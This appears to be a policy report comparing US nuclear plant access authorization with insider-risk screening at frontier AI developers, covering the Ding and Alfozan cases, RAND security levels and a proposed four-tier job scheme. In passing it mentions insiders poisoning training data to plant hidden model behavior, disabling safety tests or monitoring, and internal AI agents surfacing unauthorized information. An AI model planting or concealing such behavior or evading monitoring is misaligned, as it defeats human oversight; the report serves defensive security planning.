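# Applying nuclear access authorization to frontier AI developers

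## How nuclear plants decide whom to trust, and what AI developers have to protect

In the United States, nobody may enter the sensitive parts of a nuclear power plant without an escort until the company that runs the plant has judged that person trustworthy and reliable. The industry calls this process access authorization and the resulting permission unescorted access. People with unescorted access can enter the fenced protected area and, if their jobs require it, the vital areas inside, which hold equipment whose failure or destruction could endanger the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, writes the requirements. Companies must also keep monitoring and rechecking people for as long as they hold access.

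Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also have an insider problem. An insider is a person with authorized access who could misuse it, willingly, under pressure or by mistake. An insider at a developer may be able to take a finished model or the methods behind it. The United States has no counterpart to the NRC's rule for these companies, so the nuclear system is an obvious place to look for one. But the NRC designed that system to prevent a different harm in a different kind of workplace, so some parts should carry over far better than others.

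### One worker's path through the rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) covers people who enter a plant. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, on site or remotely. A newly hired network administrator whose job gave her that power would need authorization even if she worked from another state.

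The company cannot begin until she signs a consent form. It must tell her that she may review what it collects, correct mistakes, and withdraw her consent at any time. Withdrawing ends her application, and other plants can see that she withdrew. Either refusing to sign or falsifying her history is enough by itself for a denial.

With the administrator's consent, the company or its contractor confirms her identity, questions her past employers, reviews her credit history, talks to references outside her family and household, and obtains her criminal record. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist then assesses her. Every applicant takes a standardized psychological test, and most have a clinical interview only if their scores cross thresholds the clinician set beforehand. The administrator has the interview whatever her scores because her job is in the critical group of especially sensitive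 positions, which also includes reactor operators, armed guards and the people who grant access to others.

She must also take a drug and alcohol test under the fitness-for-duty rules in 10 CFR Part 26, which cover fatigue as well. The NRC's *Access Authorization Programs* describes drug testing, including random tests after hiring, as a major component of the system. Finally, she has to pass an examination in behavioral observation, the duty to notice and report conduct in colleagues that may signal a risk. She will repeat the training or pass the examination again about once a year.

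All of this goes to the reviewing official, the named person at the company who weighs the whole file and grants, denies or withdraws access. The official may grant access only if every element is complete and supports a finding that the applicant is trustworthy and reliable, but may deny it on disqualifying information before the file is complete. The company may rely on the information it has gathered for only 30 days. If the applicant is denied, other plants cannot let her in, even with an escort, unless she completes the full initial process.

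Once she has access, she can enter only the vital areas she needs for her work. The manager who directs that work must approve her for each one and renew the list at least every 31 days. She and her colleagues watch one another for worrying behavior. Any report of it must reach the reviewing official, who reassesses the person's status and, if there is reason for doubt, suspends or ends access while looking into it. If the police arrest her, she must report it promptly, and the official must decide on her status again the day the report arrives. Her supervisor reviews her every year. The company repeats her criminal and credit checks within three years, compared with five for most workers, and her psychological assessment within five.

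If a recheck is late, the company automatically withdraws her access until the check is finished. In most cases, she need not disclose this administrative withdrawal to the next plant. If she spends more than 30 days in a row outside any qualifying program, the company must terminate her access and she has to requalify. If the official rules against her, the company must explain the grounds, let her add information and offer an impartial internal review. She has no access during the review.

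These steps are meant to provide "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable, such that they pose no unreasonable risk to the public or to national defense. The rule specifically mentions radiological sabotage, a deliberate act against a plant that could expose the public to radiation. "High assurance" has no probability attached to it, and it would be hard to test whether a given program achieves it. In practice, doubt about a person counts against access, and the person stays outside until the doubt is resolved. This approach is defensible when wrongly denying access means one worker loses a job but wrongly granting it could contribute to a reactor accident.

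### Where the rule came from and where it is going

The NRC published the first version in May 1991, but most of what makes it so strict today was added after September 11, 2001. The agency sent plants two advisories within a month of the attacks and formal orders in February 2002. In January 2003 it issued an order specifically on access authorization, which took effect immediately. The NRC (2009) made the orders permanent and added to them in its final rule on reactor security. Several of the requirements that apply to the network administrator come from that rule, which covers people who could do harm electronically and requires companies to share information, repeat criminal and credit checks for everyone with access, and reassess people in critical jobs psychologically every five years. Existing plants had until March 31, 2010 to comply. The program took almost two decades to reach its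 current form under a regulator that could order a change at every plant at once, and AI developers have no such regulator.

The NRC now wants to loosen parts of the rule. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale. On reactor security, the agency was to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on June 26, would change both 73.56 and Part 26.

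The security rule has not yet taken effect. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026) scheduled the final version for November 23, 2026, but by September 1 the expected date had moved to January 12, 2027, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). Later that month, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told Reuters that the wider overhaul would run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on reactor designs as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order, so the security rule was still pending then. Unless the NRC finishes early, the current text governing the network administrator stays in force until at least January 2027.

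The NRC has already changed how it inspects security. In April it approved retiring eight of its eleven security inspection procedures, including the separate ones for access authorization and fitness for duty, and folded their most risk-significant elements into two new procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

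For access authorization, the proposal would make these main changes:

- "Reasonable assurance" would replace "high assurance". The NRC's commissioners decided in 2016 that the two are functionally equivalent and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.
- Companies would still check credit history at the start but would no longer repeat the check.
- Supervisors who see a worker often enough to form an informed opinion could skip the annual review.
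- Companies that join a government monitoring service, such as the FBI program that sends automatic notice of new arrests, could run their own criminal checks less often.
- Companies would audit their programs every 36 months instead of every 24, and their contractors every 24 months instead of every 12.

In their fitness-for-duty programs, companies would run fewer random drug tests on most employees outside critical safety and security jobs, and could test saliva in all circumstances.

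Some plants would get much broader relief. If a company could show that attackers could not realistically cause a serious release of radiation, even without guards, alarms or any action by operators, it could drop psychological assessments and replace full observation training with simple guidance on reporting odd behavior.

The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers guards, barriers and drills, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The NRC promised when it announced the package to replace decades-old prescriptive requirements while keeping strong protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists responded in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their defenses and that the purpose was to save them money. That criticism is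 of the whole package, and the access changes look like one of its milder parts, since most plants would keep the initial investigation, the psychological assessment and the duty to observe.

Anyone who borrows from 73.56 should therefore say which version they mean. The proposal also shows which steps the regulator thinks are worth their cost after 17 years of experience with the 2009 rule. An AI developer should consider whether those conclusions fit its own situation before adopting them. The NRC found that repeat credit checks add little at plants, where the concern is sabotage, but debt may matter more when a buyer could offer an employee money for a file. The relief from annual reviews depends on a supervisor seeing the worker regularly, which a developer with scattered staff often cannot assume. The relief for plants where human misconduct could not cause a serious radioactive release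 seems the most applicable to AI developers. It ties the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do, so a developer that made its models very hard for any one employee to copy would have a case for lighter checks.

### What a developer has to protect

A developer's most valuable possessions are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, points out that insights can't be isolated in a single digital object as weights can. They are spread across code, documents,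 messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The report lists 44 ways of attacking them, in nine categories.

The nuclear terms don't fit AI developers exactly. An escort at a plant can keep a visitor's hands off the equipment, but an escort in a research office would have to control what the visitor sees and hears. At a developer, the equivalent of unescorted access therefore has to be direct access to the most sensitive weights and insights, wherever the person is.

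Nuclear plants and AI developers also face different harms. Section 73.56 concentrates on sabotage because a catastrophe at a reactor would happen on site. Theft of fuel from a power reactor is a smaller worry, partly because the fuel is hard to move. In 2009 the NRC judged some of its usual theft protections unnecessary for reactor fuel containing plutonium, citing the weight and size of the fuel assemblies. Model weights, however, can be copied over a network or onto a storage device. The original stays in place, and the developer may not notice the theft for a long time. The thief can then use the model elsewhere, beyond the developer's control. If weights are destroyed instead, a developer with backups can restore them. For most developers, theft is therefore the main insider threat to plan for.

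One form of sabotage still matters for AI developers. An insider who tampered with training data or code could plant hidden behavior in a model that many people go on to use, and an insider who quietly disabled safety tests or monitoring could let a dangerous model through. These acts resemble radiological sabotage fairly closely, because the public bears the harm and one person in the right job might cause it. The nuclear standard needs little change for the few jobs with that power. For other jobs, the emphasis within "trustworthy and reliable" shifts toward trustworthiness. Part 26 exists because a tired or intoxicated reactor operator is dangerous in the control room, whereas a tired AI researcher is mostly at risk of spoiling an experiment. The developer has more reason to ask whether the researcher would pass on secrets for money, out of conviction or under threat.

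The level of protection needed depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, SL3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, SL4 the regular operations of the leading cyber powers, and SL5 those powers' highest-priority operations. Insiders remain a concern at SL4 and SL5, since a state can recruit or coerce an employee.

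Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary corporate security. ISL3 adds formal classification, controls on insider risk and compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their job requires. The researchers treat compartmentalization as the scheme's central principle. ISL4 and ISL5, meant to protect against highly capable states, could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of those measures might take years to prepare and need government help.

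The NRC defines the attacker that every nuclear plant must be able to defeat, and the plants build their programs to match. RAND's scales describe the security needed against each class of attacker, but leave each developer to decide which insights deserve protection, and against whom. Two developers with similar secrets could reasonably choose different levels, and commercial pressure gives developers an incentive to choose a low one.

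### Five differences that matter

The most basic difference between nuclear plants and AI developers is how their staff work. A plant runs on written procedures, and a manager can list the vital areas that a job requires. At an AI developer, much of the technical staff may need to read shared code, run experiments on a model or look at another team's results, and researchers often cannot say in advance what they will need next month. If a developer copied the access list that plant managers renew every 31 days, it might end up listing most of its researchers or delaying their work.

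Nuclear security also depends on having a physical site. Fences and gates mark the dangerous areas, and colleagues work in the same place, so they can notice when someone's behavior changes. Many AI researchers can do sensitive work from home or while traveling. The NRC's rules cover remote electronic access, which shows that remote workers can be authorized, but observing them afterwards is harder than authorizing them.

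Turnover is a less obvious difference, because nuclear workers change jobs too. The rule allows for this by requiring only the consent, disclosure and identity steps from a worker who left on good terms and reapplies within 30 days. It also requires companies to share information about past denials with one another. But an AI researcher who moves to a competitor takes along years of insights, whereas the reactor stays at the plant when a nuclear worker leaves. The two AI companies also have little reason to exchange files about the researcher.

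Revoking access protects an AI developer less than it protects a nuclear plant, because files can be copied. Canceling a plant worker's badge removes most of that person's power to do harm, while closing a developer's account prevents further copying but has no effect on files already taken. A plant can let a worker in and rely on colleagues to spot trouble later. At a developer, the files may already have been copied by then, so developers have to rely more on checks before access and on limits on what any one person can copy.

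Culture may be the hardest to change. People who apply to a nuclear plant are joining an industry that has worked under a federal vetting rule since 1991, and they know that refusing consent ends the application. AI researchers often come from universities, where people normally publish and talk freely about their work, and many can find another employer that asks fewer questions. If they were asked to report on one another's behavior, some could leave, and others might attend the training but report nothing.

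## Insider incidents at AI developers and how they screen staff now

Most of the public detail about insiders at AI developers comes from two criminal cases. In one, a jury found that a Google engineer had stolen trade secrets. In the other, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. Neither case is about stolen model weights, but both include enough dates to work out when the nuclear access authorization process might have raised doubts about the engineer.

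### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about Google's custom chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google already restricted these documents to employees whose duties related to them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

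He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Google ran software to catch confidential files leaving its network. But The Wire China reported from the trial that a member of Google's security team told the jury this copying removed the details the software looked for, such as the authors' identifiers and the folder a document came from.

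Ding uploaded the first 129 files on May 21, 2022. That month he also had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He kept uploading files until May 2, 2023, by which time he had taken more than 1,000. He spent five months of that year in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Afterwards he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and in November 2023 he pitched it to investors in Beijing, promising to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

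Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, seven months after the main uploads ended, when Ding sent 66 more files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and the investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed an affidavit that he had deleted any company files he held. The investigator closed the case. That same week, Ding had an intern scan his badge at a Google building in California so that he would appear to be at work. Google had a system meant to flag employees whose badge and login came from different places, but the company missed the mismatch.

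Ding resigned on December 26. Two or three days later someone outside Google told the company about his pitch in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within about an hour, searched his past activity and found the year of uploads. The next morning he came onto the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

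In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing too (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over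 US AI trade-secret theft*).

How much harm he did is unclear. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, and a defense expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Even so, 19 months passed between the first upload and the discovery, and a professionally trained thief could presumably have been more effective.

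A nuclear plant's pre-access checks would probably have cleared Ding. He came from two established chip-design companies, and his talks with a recruiter in China began in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. If Google had put him in the critical group, his repeat criminal and credit checks would have come due in May 2022, the month of his first upload, and nothing in the public account suggests they would have found anything. His psychological reassessment would have come due in May 2024, after he had resigned.

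Behavioral observation had a better chance of catching Ding. A supervisor reviewing him in May 2023 could have asked about his five months in China. If the intern had been trained as nuclear workers are, she would have known to report a colleague who wanted his badge scanned while he was away. But she told the court that it was not uncommon for Google employees to swipe badges for one another after the company began requiring office attendance, so she may have seen it as an ordinary favor. A report from either of them would also have come after Ding had done nearly all the copying.

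The nuclear process would have made the clearest difference on December 8. One of Google's systems records about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and another logs six million uploads and downloads. But that day Google had no one who saw the uploads, the badge records and the laptop's location together and who was required to keep Ding out until the doubts were settled. At a nuclear plant, a reviewing official has that job. Suspending Ding then would have denied him three weeks of access, including an evening when he tried to open a batch of internal documents. It would not have brought back the files in his personal account, and only a control on copying could have stopped him in 2022.

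### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he had previously worked at Meta. Prosecutors allege that around September 28, 2026, he hid a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device two days later, plugged into a USB port on the television. The device's contents were encrypted.

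Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the rest of the government's account. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. On October 5 he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, and security staff found his wallet, identification and a second, similar device inside. Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

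Prosecutors also say he asked a company productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. He also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing described in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

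Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (*Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

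The suggestion of a Saudi connection comes largely from the argument over bail, which was about whether he would flee, not whether he had spied. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had messaged him often during 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for a new AI venture, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also said that he had booked his family one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that a Saudi military official rebooked his wife and son after the arrest. His lawyers answered that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

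On November 24 a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defense argued in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

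If the allegations are true, a nuclear-style background investigation would still have found little. Checks of former employers, credit files and criminal records do not uncover private messages, and talking to someone about a job at home is not misconduct. His first annual review would have been due in July 2026, two months before the device appeared. A supervisor might have learned then that he was thinking of leaving, but many engineers think about leaving.

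Controlling access to the room looks more promising. Managers at a nuclear plant approve each person for each vital area. By the government's account, Alfozan entered the room without approval, so a list of approved people would help only if the door were locked to everyone else. Developers could also easily leave such a room off their list of vital areas because it holds no servers or files, even though a conversation between executives may be as valuable as a document when the secret is an algorithmic insight.

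OpenAI's staff found the device within two days, far faster than Google found Ding's uploads. At a nuclear plant, the case would have gone to the reviewing official on October 5 because of the second device, and the official would have had to suspend access while investigating. A developer working with the police may have a reason to wait, since taking a suspect's badge would alert him that he is being watched. That reason carries little weight under the nuclear rule because a plant can't risk leaving a possible saboteur inside.

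### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

The discovery of the device did not surprise some former OpenAI employees. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main complaint was about how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. The five also said that much of the company's research documentation had been on GitHub and Slack.

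These sources are anonymous, and people who lost an internal argument may remember it unfairly. Still, in a reply carried by AsiaOne, OpenAI disputed the extent of the problem more than its existence. The company said that the shared repository does not contain all its code or its model weights, that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it has restricted access to sensitive research. It described its recent actions as evidence that its security program works. One source said that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, which would be a large commitment.

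Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former technical program manager at OpenAI, has made a similar complaint under his own name. After a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal staff forum in early 2023 and took details of its technology, he wrote to the board that the company was doing far too little to keep foreign actors from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information, and he considers the dismissal political, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

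The access list is again the nuclear tool relevant to these complaints. Renewing it every month would have forced a manager to ask why a given engineer needed to read a given project's code. Background checks don't address unnecessary access, because even a trustworthy engineer who can read the whole repository is a valuable target for anyone able to steal a password or apply pressure.

### How far the known cases can be trusted

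Two prosecutions are a very small, nonrandom sample. An insider is prosecuted only if the company notices something and calls the authorities, and prosecutors then decide that they can win. The sample therefore omits insiders whom nobody caught and most of those whom a company quietly dismissed. Some dismissals do become known, as with the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, but a court has not necessarily tested the facts.

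Both defendants are foreign nationals, but this is weak evidence about who poses a risk. According to The Wire China, the Justice Department had been looking for this kind of case, a brazen theft of critical technology with a link to China, after its prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. Federal agents would be less likely to investigate an American who sold secrets to an American competitor.

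The cases are better evidence about how companies detect insiders. Google learned the full story from a stranger, and OpenAI learned it from an object found behind a television. The public record does not credit a colleague's report or a routine recheck in either case, though nuclear plants rely most on these two methods once someone has access. The methods may work poorly at AI developers, or the two companies may simply not have had them in a form that could work.

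### What developers now do about staff

Anthropic made the most direct company statement, telling the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. As summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the newspaper's findings, the statement does not describe what the vetting involves or who has to pass it. OpenAI gave the newspaper an even more general statement that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously.

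Anthropic was more specific with investors. In the filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, it wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after hiring. These warnings carry more weight than a press statement because a company answers to securities regulators for what it tells investors. Confirming identity, one of the first steps at a nuclear plant, is meant to catch impostors, but an employee who comes under pressure later has already passed every initial check. In that case, the developer has to notice the change or make it easy for the employee to ask for help.

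Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report, based on such sources, that OpenAI had tightened its vetting of staff, added fingerprint checks at sensitive labs and begun isolating projects from one another. By that account, the changes came as Alfozan was just joining, but his case can't show whether the vetting failed, because "enhanced vetting" could mean anything from a longer reference call to a full financial investigation. The newspaper's November 2026 account, which also relies on people familiar with the companies' plans, adds that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff.

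OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly appointed former national security officials to senior roles. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who twice served as deputy director of the CIA.

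Job postings give a rough measure of how fast the work is growing. Revelio Labs, a company that analyzes employment data, counted these postings for jobs dealing with insider risk, as 虎嗅网 reports:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

The number of postings more than doubled at both companies in a year. The numbers are still small, and not every posting leads to a hire. A former Secret Service agent cited in the article says both companies struggle to fill the jobs. Both companies have also been growing quickly, which may explain some of the increase. The article's summary dates Anthropic's nine postings to 2023, which would make the rise less steep.

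Job postings are more informative than the companies' statements because they describe actual duties. In early 2024 OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience. More recently it sought a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The senior investigator looks for threats before they cause damage, using logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and works with the legal and personnel departments. Anthropic's insider-risk investigator handles technical alerts, looks into outsiders who may be targeting employees, and conducts "sensitive interviews" with staff. The Anthropic posting lists people first among the things to investigate, ahead of data and infrastructure.

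An investigator of this kind might well have kept Ding's case open in December 2023. But the duties in these postings mostly begin after there is a suspect or an alert. At a nuclear plant, the company examines a worker's history even when nobody suspects them, and grants access only after it has the result. The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, has urged firms with a role in national security to move in that direction, with financial and social background checks, reviews of social media, polygraph tests where necessary and repeated financial checks after hiring. He was giving advice, not describing what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

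Collecting such files would create a new target. In 2026, a security startup testing Anthropic's defenses got into outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel and other business records, and within 12 hours reached employees' pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion affected a limited set of systems and did not reach weights or code. A foreign intelligence service would find credit histories and psychological assessments even more useful than pay records, because they could show which employees were in debt or distress.

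## Deciding which jobs need authorization

Before checking anyone, a developer has to decide which jobs need authorization. If it investigated every employee in depth, most of the work would go to checking people who could do little harm, and it would create the largest possible collection of personal files for a spy to steal. If it investigated too few, it would miss people with more power than their job titles suggest, such as the administrators who run its storage. Nuclear plants decide which jobs need authorization by looking at what the person in the job would be able to do.

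### How nuclear plants sort jobs

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, four groups of people need authorization at a nuclear plant:

- people who will enter protected or vital areas without an escort
- people whose duties let them affect safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, on site or remotely
- people who carry out the plan for defending the plant, such as armed officers and alarm station operators
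- the reviewing official and any contractors who review applications

Seniority does not affect whether someone needs authorization. An executive who never goes inside the fence unescorted and has no control over the plant's systems or defenses does not need it, but a junior contractor who could disrupt those systems does. The company may also require authorization for other people.

Everyone in these groups goes through the same basic investigation, but the company rechecks the critical group more often. Reactor operators and armed guards belong to the critical group because they could do serious damage themselves. Other members could help someone else do it. For example, a person who searches for weapons and explosives could let a bomb through without ever going near the reactor. These members also include people who grant access, people who know the defense plans in detail, network administrators,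 and the IT staff who secure the plant's networks.

To enter a vital area of a nuclear plant, a worker must be trusted and also be on that area's list, which managers renew at least every 31 days. The plant therefore decides separately whether it trusts a worker and whether the worker still needs to go in. When a project ends, a trusted worker comes off the list without any suggestion of wrongdoing. AI developers could cut back access in the same way if they also made these two decisions separately.

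The list applies only in non-emergency conditions, so it does not delay people responding to an accident. A developer would need a similar exception, with a review the next day, for an engineer called at night about a failed training run.

### The lighter program for newer plants

Some newer plants can run a lighter program under 10 CFR 73.120, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. It is open to plants licensed under Part 53, a newer licensing route, that also pass a separate test in the security rules. The company still needs the worker's consent, takes fingerprints, and reviews criminal and credit history. Workers still report their own arrests and watch one another's behavior, and a reviewing official still makes every decision. The main differences are these:

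- Workers do not need a psychological assessment.
- There is no critical group. The company repeats everyone's criminal check within 10 years, compared with three or five at other plants.
- The company must keep a current list of approved people, but the reviewing official reviews each person's access once a year, and nobody has to re-approve a list every 31 days.
- Workers can observe one another by video as well as in person.

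The lighter program covers the same four groups as the full one, plus people who enter certain other areas where the plant uses or stores nuclear material. The NRC reduced the requirements for each person but barely changed who is covered. This approach seems right for an AI developer too. A remote administrator with control over important systems should stay in the program even if it becomes very light.

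The 10-year interval between rechecks would not suit developers. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic later, so almost nobody at either company would have been rechecked by now.

### Four tiers for a developer

A developer can sort its jobs by asking what the worst thing is that each person could do with the access they actually have. This suggests four tiers:

1. **Ordinary staff** cannot reach sensitive insights, training systems or weights. Many people in sales, recruiting and finance would be here. They need normal hiring checks but not access authorization.
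2. **People who see sensitive insights** include most researchers, and also anyone who regularly hears or reads the same material, such as an assistant who takes notes in research meetings.
3. **People who can change training or safeguards** could plant hidden behavior in a model, weaken its safety tests or switch off monitoring.
4. **People who can move weights** could copy them out of protected storage, or could change the permissions and controls that stop others from doing so.

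Tier 2 corresponds roughly to ordinary unescorted access at a plant, and tiers 3 and 4 to the critical group. Someone who fits several tiers belongs in the highest. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took Google's documents, would have been in tier 2 unless his job also gave him control over training systems or weights.

The order of the top two tiers is debatable. One reason to put weights at the top is that nobody can recall a stolen copy, whereas colleagues may catch sabotage of a model's safeguards in code review or testing, and the developer can then repair it. But sabotage might hurt more people than theft, so a developer with weak code review and testing should treat tiers 3 and 4 alike.

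Developers can also use the nuclear critical group to identify jobs they might overlook. Network administrators belong in tier 4 if they can give themselves access to the weights, even if they have never opened the files. So do the people who approve access, because they could approve an accomplice. The person who inspects incoming training data for tampering is the nearest equivalent of the bag searcher at a nuclear plant. This job belongs in tier 3 because someone who lets poisoned data through can affect the finished model, though developers may see the work as routine and give it to contractors.

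AI tools make the sorting harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants with broad access to a company's code could show people information they aren't authorized to see. An employee's real access therefore includes whatever the company's AI agents will fetch on request. A developer that sorted people only by their own permissions could put a researcher in tier 1 who can in effect read everything through an agent.

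A company's systems also limit how small a tier can be. Former OpenAI staff complained to Reuters that most of the company's code sat in one shared repository. If a repository like that contains sensitive insights, everyone who can read it is in tier 2, whatever their job. The developer should first find out who has access to what, then remove access that people don't need, and only then decide whom to investigate.

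### Matching the tiers to existing schemes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to the measures for staff at each of RAND's insight security levels (ISLs). ISL2 includes security training, whistleblower protection and a structured process for departing staff. At ISL3, the first level meant to stop malicious insiders, the developer screens new hires for relevant roles, randomly checks workspaces and devices, and runs software that flags unusual activity.

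At ISL4, the rules start to restrict employees' private lives. Employees must report relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for some foreign travel. They can work remotely only from approved locations, and security staff may search them as they leave secure areas. People in powerful jobs must also take vacations and rotate duties, so that whoever fills in has a chance to notice misuse. At ISL5, only people with a government clearance or something equivalent can see the most protected insights. They can't work on these insights remotely, and they may have to live on site.

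These measures add to RAND's separate measures for weights, so a developer at ISL2 should not conclude that it can hire people without checking them. RAND's summary recommends that, from ISL2, a developer keep lists of who may see each body of information, but its detailed appendix recommends this only from ISL3. ISL3 seems more consistent, since ISL2 otherwise relies on managers' judgment and the company's culture.

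RAND's levels depend on the attacker rather than the job, which determines the tier. A developer worried mainly about criminals could stop at ISL3 for its tier 2 staff, but one that expected a determined state to try to steal its insights would need ISL4 for the same tier. RAND also deals almost entirely with theft, so its levels offer little guidance on sabotage by people in tier 3.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, has produced the closest thing to a ready-made tier system for jobs. Its members include data center operators, government representatives and security staff from AI developers. According to the project's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, the level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The project wants US developers to be able to reach SL5 within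 three to six months of deciding to.

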